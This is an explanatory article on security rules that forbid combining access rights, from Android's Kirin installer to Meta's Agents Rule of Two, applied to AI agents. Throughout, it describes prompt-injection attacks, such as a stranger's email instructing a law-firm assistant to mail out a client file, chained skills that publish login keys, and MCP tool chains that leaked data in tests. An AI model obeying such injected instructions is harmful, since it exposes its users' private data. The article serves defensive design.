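# Classical security rules against combining access rights, and their use for AI agents

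## Access rights, forbidden combinations and AI agents

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which files, devices and services. Most systems decide each request separately, such as whether a program may read a file or open a network connection. But some harms require several permissions, each of which can be harmless alone. For example, a program that can both read medical records and send email can send the records to anyone. Since the 1970s, researchers and system builders have devised rules against such combinations. These rules have a new use in AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses which tools to call, in what order and with what arguments. An office agent may well have access to private files, the web and outgoing email.

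### The vocabulary

A subject is a party that acts, such as a user, a program or an agent. An object is something a subject acts on, such as a file, a mailbox or a service. An access right is permission for a subject to perform one kind of operation on one object. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) arranged these rights in a table called the access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists the operations that the subject may perform on the object.

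Most cells are empty, so real systems store the matrix in pieces. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* compares storing it by column with storing it by row. Columns, called access control lists, make it easy to see which subjects can reach an object, while rows make it easy to see everything a subject can reach. The systems in common use store columns. A dangerous combination consists of rights in the same row, so in these systems it is spread across several lists, and an administrator who inspects only one of them will find nothing wrong.

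A reference monitor is the component that checks each access against the policy. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, required that nobody can tamper with it, that it runs on every access, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson's panel used GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, as an example of failure. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but the supervisor program that handled input and output ran on the user's behalf with that check mostly switched off. The supervisor also had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The US government's catalogue of security controls still includes the three requirements almost word for word, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, but none of the catalogue's standard baselines includes this control.

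Least privilege is the principle that a program or user should hold only the rights its job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that this limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact. The principle does not rule out dangerous combinations of rights, because a job may need all the rights in such a combination.

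### Harm that needs several rights

*Access Control Fundamentals* gives an example in which every access check succeeds but a private cryptographic key still leaks. File 1 holds the private key, and File 2 holds the matching public key.

| | File 1 (private key) | File 2 (public key) |
|---|---|---|
| Process 1 | read | read, write |
| Process 2 | no access | read |

The matrix gives Process 2 no access to the private key. But Process 1 can read the key and write it into File 2, which Process 2 can read. The reference monitor correctly approves all three accesses. The matrix therefore keeps the key secret only as long as Process 1 does not leak it.

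A system that judges each access right separately cannot express a rule against combining two rights. If it approves a set of rights whenever it approves each member, then it must approve {a, b} once it approves {a} and {b}. It can block the pair only by refusing a or b outright. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) states a closely related point as a theorem: two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it once they pool their capabilities. The smallest case needs three capabilities, where a and b together yield c. This deliberately simple counterexample matters for anyone who certifies components one at a time and then connects them.

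People who extend agents do this when they install skills by different authors side by side. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular task. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, describe a backup skill that copies a user's login keys into an archive in a shared folder, and a debugging skill that uploads recent files from that folder to a public clipboard service. Both have a legitimate purpose, but an attacker who can get the agent to run the backup skill and then the debugging skill can publish the keys without modifying either.

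In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) took 651 skills from a public registry, each of which passed inspection alone, and checked all 211,575 pairs against ten forbidden patterns, such as reading files together with sending data to the network. About 22 percent of the pairs matched at least one pattern. That figure is an upper bound, because the scanner inferred each skill's powers by searching its text and code for certain strings. A manual audit of 200 matches implied that about 18 percent of all matches were real risks. Gandhi and colleagues applied a stricter test to 1,587 skills from popular code repositories. They looked for a path by which data or instructions could pass from one skill to another, confirmed it with a working attack, and found two cases. The two results are not directly comparable because the collections differ, but a large part of the gap surely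 comes from what each team counted, since far fewer pairs of skills have a ready-made path between them than hold a dangerous pair of rights.

### What a ban can cover

Anyone who writes a rule against a combination faces the same choice. The rule can apply to the rights a subject holds, the accesses it has already made, or the flow of data between objects. The two key files show how these three kinds of rule differ.

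A static rule is checked against the rights a subject holds, before the subject acts. If R(s) is the set of rights in the row of subject s and F is the forbidden set, then R(s) must never contain all of F. If F is {read File 1, write File 2}, an administrator has to take one of the two rights away from Process 1. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a modern example, where an agent that can read the company database may not also hold the right to send external email or make web requests. If a proposed set of rights includes both, a filter removes the right to communicate. A closely related recent rule bars an agent session from holding three powers at once.

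A history-based rule has a verdict that depends on what the subject has already accessed. Write H(s) for the accesses s has made so far. The monitor refuses a new request r if H(s) and r together contain all of F. Process 1 may now hold both rights, and its first use of one closes off the other. (A finer version would take order into account, since a write that comes before the read cannot leak the key.)

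A flow rule prohibits any flow of data from File 1 to File 2, by any route and through any number of subjects. If Process 1 reads the private key and then writes today's date into File 2, the history-based rule blocks the write, but the flow rule allows it as long as the system can tell that the date does not depend on the key.

That proviso is hard to enforce. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of control "putting strings on information", and their example was a tax adviser who must see a client's income but must not pass it to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They wrote that computer systems with such controls were rare and the mechanisms incomplete. One such system, ADEPT, tracked the classification of everything a program read and gave all the program's output the highest classification it had met. ADEPT did not try to work out which input had influenced which output, so once a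 program had read the key, even a harmless date in its output would have been classified as highly as the key.

### How an agent works

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where an LLM is a large language model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program, the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until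 the model returns an answer without requesting another call.

The context window is all the text the model reads when it chooses its next step, and it has a maximum length. A session is one run of an agent with one context window, and it ends when someone discards that context. The session continues when the user sends a new message, because Codex includes the earlier messages and tool calls in each new prompt. It also continues when the context window runs short of space, because Codex then replaces the history with a condensed version meant to preserve the model's understanding of it. Something the model read early in a session can therefore still affect what it does hours later.

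The natural place for a reference monitor is the harness, since the model only proposes calls and the harness carries them out. *CAGE* (2026) describes how the harness in Anthropic's Claude Code validates each proposed call, checks permissions and dispatches the tool. Anderson's requirement that the monitor run on every access is harder to meet than this suggests. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. Codex also describes the permissions in the prompt, which may well make the model behave better but does not enforce them.

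Prompt injection exploits the loop by putting text in the data an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Older software is designed to keep its instructions in code, separate from its data. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes instructions for an agent as "merely another form of data". Both arrive in the same context window, so a web page, calendar entry or tool output can carry a command.

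Telling the model to ignore every instruction it finds would rule out too much useful behaviour. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of an agent that is asked to summarise an issue on a software project's site, finds that the issue depends on another, and decides to summarise both. The text on the page changed the task in a way that helped the user. Agents also rely on instructions in tool documentation to learn how to use tools. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that a harmful injection differs from a useful adjustment in where the text came from and in how far it changes the task. Web browsers face a similar problem with third-party scripts, but a browser usually knows which address a script came from and can confine it. They argue that current agents have no dependable way to identify where text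 came from or to confine its effects.

The main difference from older software is that an agent, because of the loop, composes its requests as it runs. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, call it "a subject that writes its own program". An ordinary program's code fixes the requests it can make, so a reviewer can read the code, or analyse it automatically, to learn why the program needs two rights and whether it ever combines them. An agent asked for a report might draft one locally from approved records or send the same records to a hosted analysis service, and the user would not see which it chose. A reviewer can therefore check only the agent's rights in advance, and the agent might make any set of calls those rights permit.

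Wei and Xiong slightly overstate the change when they present this as a break with sixty years of access control, which they say assumed that trusted code determines the requests. Anderson's panel designed the reference monitor to guard against users who could write and run any program on a shared machine. But Anderson's malicious user had an account on the system. With an agent, the program can be hostile even when the user is honest, because a stranger can supply part of it in an email.

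### The law-firm assistant

A constructed example helps compare the rules. A law firm's assistant is an AI agent that can read client files, read the inbox, fetch web pages and send email. The firm's lawyers need all four rights for ordinary work, so applying least privilege removes none of them. The assistant can make the same three kinds of call on two different days.

| | Hostile trace | Honest trace |
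|---|---|---|
| The lawyer's request | Summarise a client's file and check the inbox for news of the case | Send the client a copy of the file, at the address in the client's latest email |
| Call 1: read a client file | The assistant reads the file | The assistant reads the file |
| Call 2: read the inbox | It opens a stranger's email with a hidden instruction to mail the file to an outside address | It opens the client's email, which asks for the file and gives an address |
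| Call 3: send email | The file goes to the stranger | The file goes to the client |

The access matrix permits every call in both columns. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes this general pattern, in which no single call is unsafe and the risk comes from how the calls interact. Both recipients are outside the firm, and both addresses reached the assistant in an email, so neither fact distinguishes the two traces. The difference is that the lawyer asked for the file to be sent in the honest trace but not in the hostile one, and the matrix does not record this.

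*ToolFence* (2026) describes a worse variant, in which a user asks an agent to make a payment and an attacker's message changes only the account. The agent still calls the tool the user expected. The law firm would have the same problem if the lawyer had asked for the file to be sent and a stranger's email had supplied the address.

The assistant does not use its right to fetch web pages in either trace, but a rule that ignores this right will let data leak. A web page can carry an injection as easily as an email can, and a request for a page can carry data out of the firm in its URL.

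The firm wants a rule that stops the hostile trace, preferably before the third call, and lets the honest one finish.

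## Android rules that refused apps with certain sets of permissions

The earliest a rule could stop the hostile trace is when someone decides which rights to give the assistant, before it starts work. Phones provide the clearest example of a rule that acts this early. *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel, 2009) presented Kirin, an Android installer that compared each new app's declared permissions with nine forbidden patterns. Kirin rejected any app that matched a pattern, without running it or reading its code.

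### The manifest

Android suited this kind of check because every app came with a manifest, a file in which the developer lists the app's components and the permissions it needs. A permission is a text label, such as INTERNET or RECORD_AUDIO, that gives access to one protected function of the phone. *Understanding Android Security* (Enck, 2009) explains how early versions of Android enforced these permissions. Each app ran under its own user identity, which kept it out of other apps' files. A reference monitor checked an app's permissions whenever it contacted another app's components, and further checks guarded the network, camera and microphone. An app without the INTERNET permission could not open a network connection even if an attacker took control of it. Permissions were set at installation and stayed the same until someone reinstalled the app, so the manifest set an upper limit on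 the app's rights before the app first ran.

The manifest also shows which intents an app responds to. Intents are the messages Android apps use to communicate, and many carry an action string that names the kind of event or request, such as VIEW for displaying a picture. An app subscribes to the action strings it can handle.

Without Kirin, only the user judged the permissions as a set. Android granted low-risk "normal" permissions automatically and listed the "dangerous" ones on a screen with OK and Cancel buttons, so the user had to accept all of them or do without the app. Enck pointed out that Android had no way to state a condition on several permissions at once. As a deliberately simple example, he asked whether one app should have access to both the microphone and the internet.

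An early version of Kirin expressed such conditions in logic, and an engine on the phone tried to prove that each manifest met them. The network provider, an employer or the user could supply the conditions. This version found several vulnerabilities in the apps that shipped with Android. The nine-rule version is far simpler because it only compares lists.

### From a threat to a rule

Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel derived their rules in five steps adapted from methods for working out a system's security requirements. One rule targets apps that eavesdrop on phone calls.

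1. List the assets. Android's permission labels make a convenient inventory, because Google had already put labels on the functions it wanted to protect. The assets here are the microphone's input and the information that a call is in progress.
2. Work out how apps normally use them. Android tells apps when a call begins so that they can react to it, for example by pausing music, and it gives apps an interface for recording sound.
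3. Look for abuses that would breach confidentiality, integrity or availability. An app could wait in the background, start recording when a call begins and upload the result.
4. State a requirement that rules out the abuse. No app may be able to detect calls, record sound and send data to the internet.
5. Restate the requirement in terms the mechanism can check. Kirin has only the manifest, so the requirement becomes a ban on holding the phone-state, audio-recording and internet permissions together. A separate permission for processing outgoing calls also reveals that a call has begun, so a second rule covers that one.

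The eavesdropper needs all three permissions, while many harmless apps need only two. A voice-chat app needs the microphone and the internet, and a sound recorder that pauses for calls needs the microphone and the phone state. But a voice-chat app that pauses for calls needs all three, so the rule rejects it too.

| Rule | What one app may not have | The harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permission to turn on debugging for other apps | Tampering with another app |
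| 2 | Phone state, audio recording, internet | Recording calls and uploading them |
| 3 | Processing of outgoing calls, audio recording, internet | The same, for outgoing calls |
| 4 | Precise location, internet, notice that the phone has started | Tracking the user continuously |
| 5 | Approximate location, internet, notice that the phone has started | The same, less precisely |
| 6 | Receiving and writing text messages | Hiding or altering incoming messages |
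| 7 | Sending and writing text messages | Sending messages and erasing the traces |
| 8 | Installing and removing home-screen shortcuts | Swapping a shortcut for a lookalike |
| 9 | Permission to set preferred apps, plus the CALL action string | Replacing the phone's dialler |

Eight of the nine rules concern combinations of permissions, while rule 1 bars a single permission. Location and internet access are enough to track someone, but almost every map app needs both. Rules 4 and 5 therefore bar an app with both only if it can also start itself when the phone starts. This ability is useful for tracking, but most map apps can do without it.

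That condition makes the rules less restrictive but easier to evade. A tracker that waits for the user to open it passes. So does one that starts with the phone and sends its location by text message, because no rule bars combining location access with sending texts. Some honest apps also fail. FriendTracker, a sample app Enck uses to teach Android programming, starts with the phone and follows its location. A finished version would also fetch friends' positions from a web service, and so would break rule 4 (or rule 5, if it used approximate location).

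### The formal test and its results

Write P(a) for the permissions that app a requests and A(a) for the action strings it can receive. A rule r consists of a set of permissions P(r) and a set of action strings A(r), either of which may be empty. The app fails the rule when both sets are contained in its own:

fail(a, r) is true exactly when P(r) ⊆ P(a) and A(r) ⊆ A(a).

Kirin installs the app only if it passes every rule. For rule 2, A(r) is empty, so only the three permissions matter. An app that requests those three and permission to vibrate fails, but the same app without internet access passes. A failing app can always pass a rule by dropping any one item on that rule's list, but never by requesting more permissions. The test allows no exceptions, even for an app whose users want it to record their calls.

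Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel ran the rules on 311 popular apps that were in Android's official store in January 2009. Twelve failed, and ten still failed after the researchers refined one rule. They judged that five of the ten had dangerous functions and that users should install them only with great caution. The other five held dangerous rights but had reasonable uses for them. The paper's figure of 1.6 percent covers only the first five. All ten make up 3.2 percent, which better measures how often Kirin would obstruct users.

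Even 3.2 percent is a low rate, and it is the best evidence for the approach because it shows that an installer in 2009 could refuse these combinations and still accept nearly all popular apps. It is much weaker evidence that the rules catch malware, since a sample of popular apps from the official store probably contains very little of it.

The Kirin paper also describes limits that no choice of rules would remove. Some harms need only one permission, such as sending text messages to premium-rate numbers. Permission labels do not distinguish between recipients, so INTERNET covers both a weather service and a thief's server. Kirin does not track what an app has done, so it cannot allow a network connection before a recording and refuse one afterwards. Beyond the limits the paper names, checking one manifest at a time misses apps that pool their permissions and apps that trick a more privileged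 app into acting for them.

### Combinations learned from malware

Once researchers had large collections of Android malware, they could search them for permission combinations typical of malware. Liang and Du did this in *Permission-Combination-based Scheme for Android Mobile Malware Detection* (2014), using 1,260 malware samples from 49 families and 741 ordinary apps. For each combination of k permissions, they computed the share of a malware family that requested it, F_m, and the share of ordinary apps that did, F_b. A combination became a rule if F_m − F_b was at least 90 percentage points. They analyzed each family separately because text-message fraud dominated the collection and would have obscured the patterns in other malware. Of the 1,260 samples, 571 signed their victims up to premium services by text message, so harm that needs only one permission was common.

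They then tested the rules on 980 malware samples and 401 ordinary apps that they had kept out of the rule-making.

| Permissions per rule (k) | Malware caught | Ordinary apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.63% | 50.62% |
| 2 | 95.82% | 55.89% |
| 3 | 94.39% | 44.64% |
| 4 | 94.49% | 38.65% |
| 5 | 90.51% | 38.90% |
| 6 | 83.57% | 12.47% |

Single permissions are nearly useless as a test because they flag half of all ordinary apps. Combinations of six permissions do much better. Liang and Du report a detection rate of up to 96 percent and correct recognition of up to 88 percent of ordinary apps, but no single setting achieves both.

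Even the six-permission rules would be hard to use for refusing apps outright. If 100 of 10,000 apps were malicious, the rules would catch about 84 of them but also flag about 1,235 harmless apps, or roughly 15 false alarms for every malicious app caught. The rules might well be useful for choosing which apps to inspect more closely.

The learned rules also differ from Kirin's in that they can include permissions the malware doesn't need to do harm. One rule for a malware family called Geinimi consists of reading contacts, writing contacts and setting the wallpaper. The samples happened to request the wallpaper permission, but it presumably has nothing to do with the harm, so a malware author could drop it and lose nothing. An eavesdropping app that drops audio recording to get past Kirin can no longer eavesdrop. Kirin's rules should therefore be harder to evade for an attacker who has read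 them, at least until the attacker finds a method they don't cover.

### Permissions granted while an app runs

Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, users have granted dangerous permissions while an app is running instead of at installation, and they can revoke them later, according to the Android Open Source Project. Google's *Permissions on Android* advises developers to ask as late as possible. For instance, an app that sends voice messages should request the microphone only after the user has pressed the button to send one. The user can then see what the permission is for, which was not clear from a list at installation.

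This helps with single permissions but does little about combinations, because each prompt covers one permission or one group of related permissions. CommonsWare's *Requesting Permissions* explains that Android treats internet access as a normal permission, which needs no prompt, because so many apps want it. Permission to be notified when the phone has started is also normal. The user of a call recorder might therefore approve phone access one week and the microphone the next, and never be asked about the upload. For the location tracker of rule 4, the only prompt would be for location.

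Kirin's test would still work under this arrangement, because developers must still list dangerous permissions in the manifest. But it would be stricter than before, because it would reject apps over permissions that the user might never grant. The test could instead run at each permission prompt and withhold only the permission that would complete a forbidden set. The app would then install but lose the function that needs that permission.

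Google Play Protect, Android's built-in scanner for harmful apps, still refuses some apps at installation, but under a narrower rule. It blocks an app that the user downloaded through a web browser, messaging app or file manager if the app declares any of four permissions. Google lists these as receiving text messages, reading them, listening to notifications and using the accessibility functions. 9to5Google reports that fraudsters use them to intercept one-time passwords and spy on the screen. Each barred combination pairs a permission with an untrusted source, so checking the manifest alone could not detect it.

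Enhanced fraud protection covered about 2.8 billion devices in 185 markets as of early 2026, according to Bayton's *What is enhanced fraud protection, and can it block enterprise apps?* It can raise the same kind of false alarm as Kirin, blocking a company's own app if staff install it from a downloaded file.

### The rule applied to the law-firm assistant

The law firm could write a Kirin rule against holding {read client files, read the inbox, send email}. It would also need a rule against {read client files, fetch web pages}, because web access can both bring in hostile instructions and send client data out. The assistant holds all four rights, so it breaks both rules and the firm's software refuses to set it up, which prevents the honest trace as well as the hostile one.

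To satisfy both rules, the firm can take away the assistant's access to the client files, which would make it useless for either trace. Or it can take away web access and either the inbox or outgoing email. If the assistant can't read the inbox, the lawyer has to find the client's address and type it into the request. If the assistant can't send email, it can prepare the message but the lawyer has to send it. Either way, the lawyer has to do one of the honest trace's three steps by hand.

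The firm could not avoid this choice by switching rights on and off during a session. If the assistant read a client file, lost the right to read files and then gained the right to send email, it would never hold the full set at once, but the file's text would still be in its context window. So a test like Kirin's has to count every right the assistant will hold at any time in the session.

Kirin was tolerable because only ten of 311 popular apps had a forbidden set of permissions. A strict rule of this kind would probably reject most of the AI office assistants that a firm would want to buy, because people want these assistants specifically to read documents and correspondence and then act on what they read.

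This check is easy to apply to AI agents, because software can compare an agent's list of tools with a list of barred combinations almost instantly. The check runs before the model has read anything, so injected text cannot affect the result. The five steps also apply to agents, with the tool list as the inventory of assets.

Agents lack a complete and fixed declaration of what they can do. Even Android's manifest was somewhat incomplete. Enck describes permission checks that developers wrote into an app's code, where they did not appear in the manifest, and Liang and Du note that malware that breaks through the system's protections doesn't need to declare anything. But an app without the INTERNET label ordinarily had no internet access. In an agent's tool list, a single entry for running shell commands may cover reading files, opening network connections and sending email, depending on what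 the surrounding system allows. Tools on outside servers can also change after the check while keeping the same names on the list.

The ten apps Kirin flagged were also easier to sort into dangerous and reasonable ones because each had a settled purpose against which its permissions could be judged. The law-firm assistant's purpose changes with every request, and at setup nobody has made a request yet.

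## Rules that bar an agent session from holding three powers at once

Kirin fixed an app's limits at installation. A rule for AI agents can instead apply to a single session, so a firm can give the same assistant different limits for different requests. In October 2025, Meta published such a rule, which lets a session combine any two of three powers and requires supervision if it has all three. The rule's name comes from an older rule for browser code, and most of its content comes from a warning to people who connect their own tools to language models.

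### From browser code to AI agents

Chromium is the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates its Rule of 2 to 2019. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a piece of code may have at most two of these features:

- It handles untrustworthy input, meaning data that comes from an unverified source or has a complicated format.
- Its authors wrote it in an unsafe language such as C or C++, where a programming mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite the program's memory.
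- It runs with high privilege, for example with access to everything the user can reach.

A hostile website can send an image that exploits a memory bug in the code that decodes it, giving the attacker that code's privileges. As of March 2019, all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical bugs obviously involved memory corruption. The security team therefore generally turns down any change that handles untrusted input in a memory-unsafe language with high privileges. The developer can rewrite the decoder in a safe language such as Rust, run it in a sandbox with few privileges, or accept only input whose source the browser can verify cryptographically. The project makes exceptions for a few components that it trusts to handle hostile input, and it admits that some existing code still breaks the rule.

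In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Willison warned against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally all at once. An attacker can easily trick such an agent into sending out the private data. He was writing partly for people who assemble their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, which are offered by programs called MCP servers. Vendors had mostly fixed such leaks in their own products by closing the route through which the data left, but they cannot control which tools a user combines. Even a single MCP server can provide all three powers, as GitHub's did. It could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code and publish changes where an attacker could see them.

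Willison seems to have arrived at the trifecta independently, since someone pointed out Chromium's rule to him two months later. The two rules match closely if the language model takes the place of the unsafe language. Chromium's developers can remove the unsafe language by rewriting code in Rust, without taking any functions away from the user. No equivalent rewrite exists for a language model, which may follow instructions in anything it reads. The trifecta assumes this weakness and divides privilege into two powers, reading private data and sending it out. Every way of satisfying the agent rule therefore removes or narrows something the user might want.

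### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) drew on both ideas and defined three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes deleting a file, making a payment or altering a setting. An unsupervised session must have at most two of the three properties. If a session needs all three, a person must approve its actions or they must pass another reliable check. An agent can also start a new session with a fresh context window.

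Property C is broader than the third part of the trifecta. Willison (2025) welcomed this in *New prompt injection papers* because the trifecta covers only data theft, while an injected instruction can also make an agent cause damage.

Meta intends the rule to last until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, so more resistant models could weaken the case for it. The rule is also a minimum, since an agent that satisfies it can still make mistakes or hold more rights than it needs. Meta tells developers to apply least privilege as well.

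Meta's three other examples show that developers often limit a property instead of removing it. A travel assistant (AB) reads the web and the user's private details, but a person confirms every booking or payment, and the assistant may not visit web addresses it composed. A research assistant (AC) sends requests across the web from a browser with no saved logins, and it has little private information beyond what the user types. An internal coding agent (BC) changes live systems with little human involvement, but a filter checks who wrote each piece of text before the agent reads it.

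The travel assistant can still spend the user's money once someone confirms, so it could equally be classed as an agent with all three properties that operates under the supervision exception. Either way, its safety depends on how carefully people check what they approve, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

### The law-firm assistant in each configuration

Meta works through the three possible pairs for an email assistant. The same pattern gives the law firm three designs.

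| Configuration | What the firm changes | Hostile trace | Honest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC, without untrusted input | The assistant sees email only from verified clients and colleagues, and web pages only from trusted sources | Stops at call 2, because the stranger's email never reaches the model | Finishes |
| AC, without sensitive access | The assistant loses the client files and the firm's inbox, and gets a separate mailbox | Stops at call 1 | Stops at call 1 |
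| AB, without free action | The assistant can email only approved addresses unless a lawyer checks the message, and it cannot compose web addresses | Stops at call 3, unless a lawyer approves the message | Finishes, after a lawyer's approval if the address is new |

Two of the designs let the honest trace finish, whereas a Kirin rule would have blocked the assistant from being set up at all. They improve on Kirin by describing rights more finely. Kirin used Android's permission labels, which could not express "email from clients only". Meta's rule lets a developer narrow a right until the property no longer applies.

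The BC design is harder to achieve than it looks in the table. A client's file usually contains letters and court papers from the opposing side, so reading the file can bring in hostile text even if the inbox contains none. The firm could filter the file by author, as Meta's coding agent does, but then the assistant could not summarise the documents a lawyer might most need summarised. It would also miss news of the case from a witness not on the list of verified senders.

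An inbox gives an agent two properties at once, because strangers can write to it and it holds private correspondence. The AC design therefore excludes the inbox, which leaves an assistant for research in public sources.

AB probably suits the firm best. The assistant can read everything, and the attack fails only at the last step, because the stranger's address is not on the list. But the firm needs a separate list for each file, since with a single list of all its clients, an injected instruction could make the assistant send one client's file to another.

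### The order in which a session gains the three properties

Meta also allows a session to move from one pair of properties to another. In its example, the agent starts with AC so that it can use the internet, then permanently loses its ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. Meta omits the details of such switches but advises developers to stop an attack from completing the chain A → B → C.

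An attacker can steal data only if the injected instruction and the private data are in the context window together and the agent then sends something out. Revoking the agent's read access does not remove text already in the context, but revoking its ability to send prevents anything more from going out.

Let t(A) be the moment when untrusted text first enters the context, and t(B) the moment when private data first enters it. An attacker can complete the theft only if the agent can communicate after both moments. The table applies this to all six orders in which a session can gain A, B and C, assuming that a session that gains C first or second loses it before the last property arrives.

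| Order | Example | Can the theft finish? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Reads a web page, reads a client file, gains email | Yes |
| B, A, C | Reads a client file, reads a web page, gains email | Yes |
| A, C, B | Reads a web page, sends an enquiry, loses email and web access, reads a client file | No |
| C, A, B | Sends an enquiry, reads a web page, loses email and web access, reads a client file | No |
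| B, C, A | Reads a client file, emails it to the client, loses email, reads stored web pages | No |
| C, B, A | Sends an enquiry, reads a client file, loses email, reads stored web pages | No |

If the session keeps C throughout, it ends up with all three properties in every order, and the theft can always finish.

Meta's example follows the order A, C, B. The order B, C, A is just as safe against theft and may be more useful to the law firm. A lawyer could type in the client's address, have the assistant send the file, and then let it read untrusted material in the same session once it can no longer send anything.

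Meta probably meant its chain as a list of what an attack needs, because a developer who read it as a strict order would miss the law firm's hostile trace. In that trace, the assistant reads the client file (B), then reads the stranger's email (A), then sends the file (C). The honest trace has the same order. Opening the inbox first would only change the order to A, B, C, because the assistant needs both the file and the address before it can send the file. So no one-way switch can block the hostile trace and let the honest one through.

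A switch that disables only communication also leaves part of C in place. If the assistant could still edit or delete client files after reading a hostile web page, an attacker could destroy records without receiving any data. When the switch disables communication, it must also make the assistant's access to internal systems read-only.

### Harm without private data

Meta's original diagram labelled every overlap between two properties "safe". Willison objected in November 2025 that an agent with the ability to read untrusted input and change state may do harm even without access to anything private. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

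Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without B can act freely, but only on systems that do not matter to its user's security, such as a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply keeps the rule intact but makes B much broader than a reader might expect. Suppose the law firm's AC assistant browses the web and sends email from the firm's own address. It has no access to client files, yet an injected instruction could make it send fake invoices in the firm's name. On Ayzenberg's reading, the firm's email account is a sensitive system, so this assistant has all three properties and breaks the rule. To stay within AC, it would need an address that recipients do not associate with the firm.

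The rule therefore works differently for theft and damage. Theft requires three separate powers, but damage requires only untrusted input and the ability to change something important, since that ability already includes access to a sensitive system. Developers who check only for confidential data will overlook the risk of damage.

An AB agent can also do harm, because an injected instruction can put a false statement into a summary. Meta counts misinformation in a response among the less serious consequences of prompt injection, but it could be serious for a lawyer who relies on the summary in court.

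### Surveys of MCP tools

Meta suggests that tools could declare their properties when an agent calls them. The developer's policy would then allow the call, refuse it or ask for approval. This requires someone to sort tools into A, B and C correctly. Two large surveys give some idea of how well that can work.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers. They looked for tools that bring in outside text, tools that read private data and tools that send text out. These classes correspond roughly to A, B and C, although they leave out tools that only change state. The sorting had two stages:

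1. A language model read each tool's description and the inputs it accepts, then assigned it to any classes that applied. Three people reviewed the results and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage marked 5,666 tools as potentially risky.
2. The researchers had an agent run the tools, where possible with planted secrets that would be easy to recognise in the logs. A model and the three reviewers then checked what each tool had done. This stage confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7 percent of the total.

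In the first stage, the reviewers agreed with 85.5 percent of the classes the model assigned, and the model found 98 percent of those the reviewers thought correct. In the second stage, the figures were 95.1 and 98.8 percent. The reviewers agreed with one another fairly well, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But in the first stage they saw the model's reasoning while judging its answers, which may have brought their answers closer to the model's.

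Some of the tools excluded when the count fell from 5,666 to 1,062 may still be harmful. About 30 percent of the servers required credentials that were hard to obtain, such as those requiring a credit card or a company account. Others needed complicated setups or failed to run. A cautious firm would treat 5,666 as closer to an upper limit and 1,062 as a lower limit.

Of the 1,062 confirmed tools, 1,043 belonged to only one class and two belonged to all three. Only two servers offered all three classes, so a check of one server at a time would pass nearly all of them. The danger arises when a user connects several servers. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains with one tool from each class, nine of which used tools on different servers, and turned off requests for human approval. Nine of the ten chains leaked private data at least once in ten attempts.

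The classes probably overlap more than the labels show, however. Zhao and colleagues give reading email as an example of private access, yet they also used a Gmail reading tool to bring hostile text into one of their chains. In another chain, one Microsoft 365 tool read the hostile email and a second collected the private ones, although either kind of tool exposes the agent to both. Only 11 confirmed tools counted as sources of both outside text and private data, which is suspiciously few for a collection with 54 communication and email servers. This suggests that many labels recorded only a tool's main use.

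*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines source code instead of descriptions. It covers 90,200 tools on 10,121 servers collected between April and July 2025, so it provides little evidence of how tools have changed since the first survey. Its program, SCAN-MCP, finds the code behind each tool and uses a language model to list where data enters and what the tool can do with it, such as write a file or contact a network. For each pair of tools on a server, the model then judges whether one could feed or enable the other. Ordinary code assembles these links into chains of up to four tools and discards chains that fail certain checks.

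SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports of possible security flaws, of which 8,422 involved a chain of tools. Zha and colleagues tested the 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers by hand and reproduced 124 of them, or 83 percent. They reproduced 19 of the 20 reports that involved chains. When they tried the final tool of each of those 19 chains on its own, it never produced the harmful effect, which is good evidence that the harm came from the combination.

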